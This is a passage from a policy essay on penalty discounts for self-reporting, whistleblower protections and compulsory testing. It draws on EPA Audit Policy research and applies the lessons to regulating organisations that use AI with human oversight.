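
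Buyers can also encourage self-reporting through their contracts. A hospital could agree not to cancel the contract if a developer reports a failure within ten days and fixes it within sixty, and could demand heavy damages for a failure the developer hid. Kaplow and Shavell point out that their reasoning also applies to private arrangements, such as when employers treat staff more leniently for admitting to theft or drug use.

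### What happened when polluters reported themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered such a discount since 1995. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks can avoid all of the fine that is based on the violation's seriousness. It must report within 21 days, normally fix the problem within 60 days, and take steps to prevent a repeat. If it found the violation some other way, the reduction is 75 percent. By Kaplow and Shavell's rule, a 75 percent reduction should persuade a company to report only if it sees at least a 25 percent chance of detection. The EPA can still charge a company for whatever it saved by breaking the rules.

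Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies that reported themselves policed themselves better afterwards, improving both their compliance and their environmental performance. They also found that regulators moved inspections away from these companies.

An earlier version of the study, Toffel and Short (2008), gives detailed figures, which may differ from the published ones. Toffel and Short matched 688 facilities that had disclosed a violation with facilities that had not. Each match was in the same industry and had the same record of inspections, violations and enforcement actions in each of the two previous years. The full sample had 19,986 facilities, which they followed for up to five years after the disclosure. They counted inspections under the Clean Air Act and abnormal releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank.

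| Change after disclosure, compared with similar facilities | Abnormal releases | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| All facilities that disclosed | 20% fewer | 17% fewer |
| Those with no recent violations | 23% fewer | 23% fewer |
| Those with recent violations | no clear change | no clear change |

A voluntary report was a good sign only from a facility that already had a clean record. A buyer of AI could likewise give more weight to a candid report from a developer whose earlier statements had passed an outside check.

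The study does not prove that self-policing caused the improvement. A facility that had just hired a conscientious manager might have both disclosed more and spilled less. Toffel and Short found no difference in earlier trends between the two groups, which makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out. Part of the evidence is also self-reported, since the figures on abnormal releases came from the facilities' own reports to the EPA.

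The reports covered mostly minor matters. *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff, Sanchirico and colleagues, 2002) compared violations that companies disclosed under the policy with those the EPA found through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 percent of the disclosed violations and 17 percent of the others. In one batch of 600 violations that the EPA publicised, 511 were apparently a telephone company's failures to tell local authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

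Companies may have reported small failures and hidden large ones, but some of the worst cases could not appear in the figures because the policy excluded violations that caused serious harm. An AI company might similarly report a missing training certificate and say nothing about reviewers who approve everything. Readers should check whether a self-report includes any failure that was damaging to admit.

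### Watching companies and threatening them

Researchers disagree about whether inspections make companies more likely to report themselves. Stretesky's *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that had disclosed violations with 551 that had not, and found no evidence that inspections or enforcement increased disclosure. But Toffel and Short cite other studies, including one of their own, in which facilities under closer scrutiny were more likely to disclose. Kaplow and Shavell's model predicts that closer scrutiny will increase disclosure, though a company may also disclose because an inspector has just explained the rules.

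Scrutiny seems to matter more after a company has promised to police itself. Short and Toffel's 2010 study covered hundreds of industrial facilities from 1993 to 2003. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, facilities that regulators watched closely improved their compliance, but those that began to police themselves only after the EPA threatened punishment did not. Short argues that open threats lead companies to treat honesty as a contest with the regulator.

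This weakens the case for a scheme that relies on the threat of an audit. It suggests that regular, unannounced checks of everyone would work better than a warning letter to a suspected offender. It also casts doubt on the EPA's practice of inspecting self-reporters less often. That is a sensible use of inspectors while the reports are honest, but if companies learn that reporting a violation brings years of fewer inspections, careless ones will report something trivial to avoid scrutiny.

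The EPA now takes disclosures through an online system. According to the National Law Review, more than 10,000 organisations have disclosed violations since 1995, and the agency spot-checks the simpler disclosures, which concern rules on reporting chemicals. Spot checks can show whether a disclosure is accurate, but inspectors have to visit companies that disclosed nothing to find out whether they have violations too. An AI regulator would likewise have to sample from all organisations that use high-risk systems, not just those that sent in a report.

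### Staff who report wrongdoing

Employees can raise the chance of detection by reporting failures, without additional audits. In the hospital example, auditors have a 14 percent chance of discovering the failure. If there is also an independent 20 percent chance that a doctor reports it, the combined chance is 31.2 percent (1 − 0.86 × 0.80). The expected fine rises to $312,000, slightly more than the hospital saves by hiding the problem.

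Staff can also tell auditors where to look. A random sample may miss a branch where a supervisor approves refusals in bulk every Friday afternoon, but an auditor who is told about it can check the timestamps within an hour. Auditors still have to check such tips, because an employee may be mistaken or have a grudge.

The Illinois law bars developers from using rules or contracts to stop covered employees disclosing violations, and from retaliating against those who do. Levi and colleagues add that large developers must offer staff a reasonable way to report problems anonymously inside the company. If a large company has received no such reports in a year, its staff may not trust the process.

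A hospital that uses the developer's model is outside this law, but it could promise its own staff the same protection and give them the auditor's direct contact details. Small teams need particular care because a manager with only two loan officers can easily guess which one complained.

### Do penalties discourage organisations from looking?

An organisation that tests its overseers may create evidence that others use against it. Pfaff and colleagues describe how the brewer Coors, in Colorado, conducted its own investigation and found that beer spilled during production was releasing illegal amounts of ethanol. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known about the problem without the company's work. Other companies could reasonably conclude that they were better off not looking for such problems.

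Penalties could likewise discourage organisations from testing their human oversight. Suppose outsiders have a 14 percent chance of discovering that a hospital's doctors miss too many errors, but a 50 percent chance once a test report is in its files. With a $1 million fine, running the test raises the expected penalty from $140,000 to $500,000. Protecting staff who report bad results adds to this disincentive, because they can report a bad result only if the hospital runs the test.

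A reduced penalty makes testing worthwhile only if it is below $140,000, since the test costs money too. If the regulator sets it that low, neglecting oversight also becomes cheaper. The discount that best encourages organisations to look for failures is therefore larger than the discount that keeps deterrence unchanged.

Several American states went further and let companies keep their environmental self-audits out of court. Some also offered immunity for violations that companies reported and fixed. The EPA opposed such laws as too broad. Secrecy would be a poor solution for AI oversight, even if private reviews encourage staff to speak frankly, because patients and customers need to know how many errors overseers catch.

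A better solution is to make the test compulsory. A hospital that could not produce a recent seeded-error test would pay the full fine, so it could no longer avoid a penalty by staying ignorant. A hospital that truthfully reported that its doctors caught only 60 percent of planted errors would pay nothing if it fixed the problem by a deadline. If it reported 90 percent and an outside test found 60, the regulator could fine it for a false report once the auditor had ruled out chance and differences between the tests. An outsider should choose the planted errors or approve them in advance, so that they are not too easy to catch.
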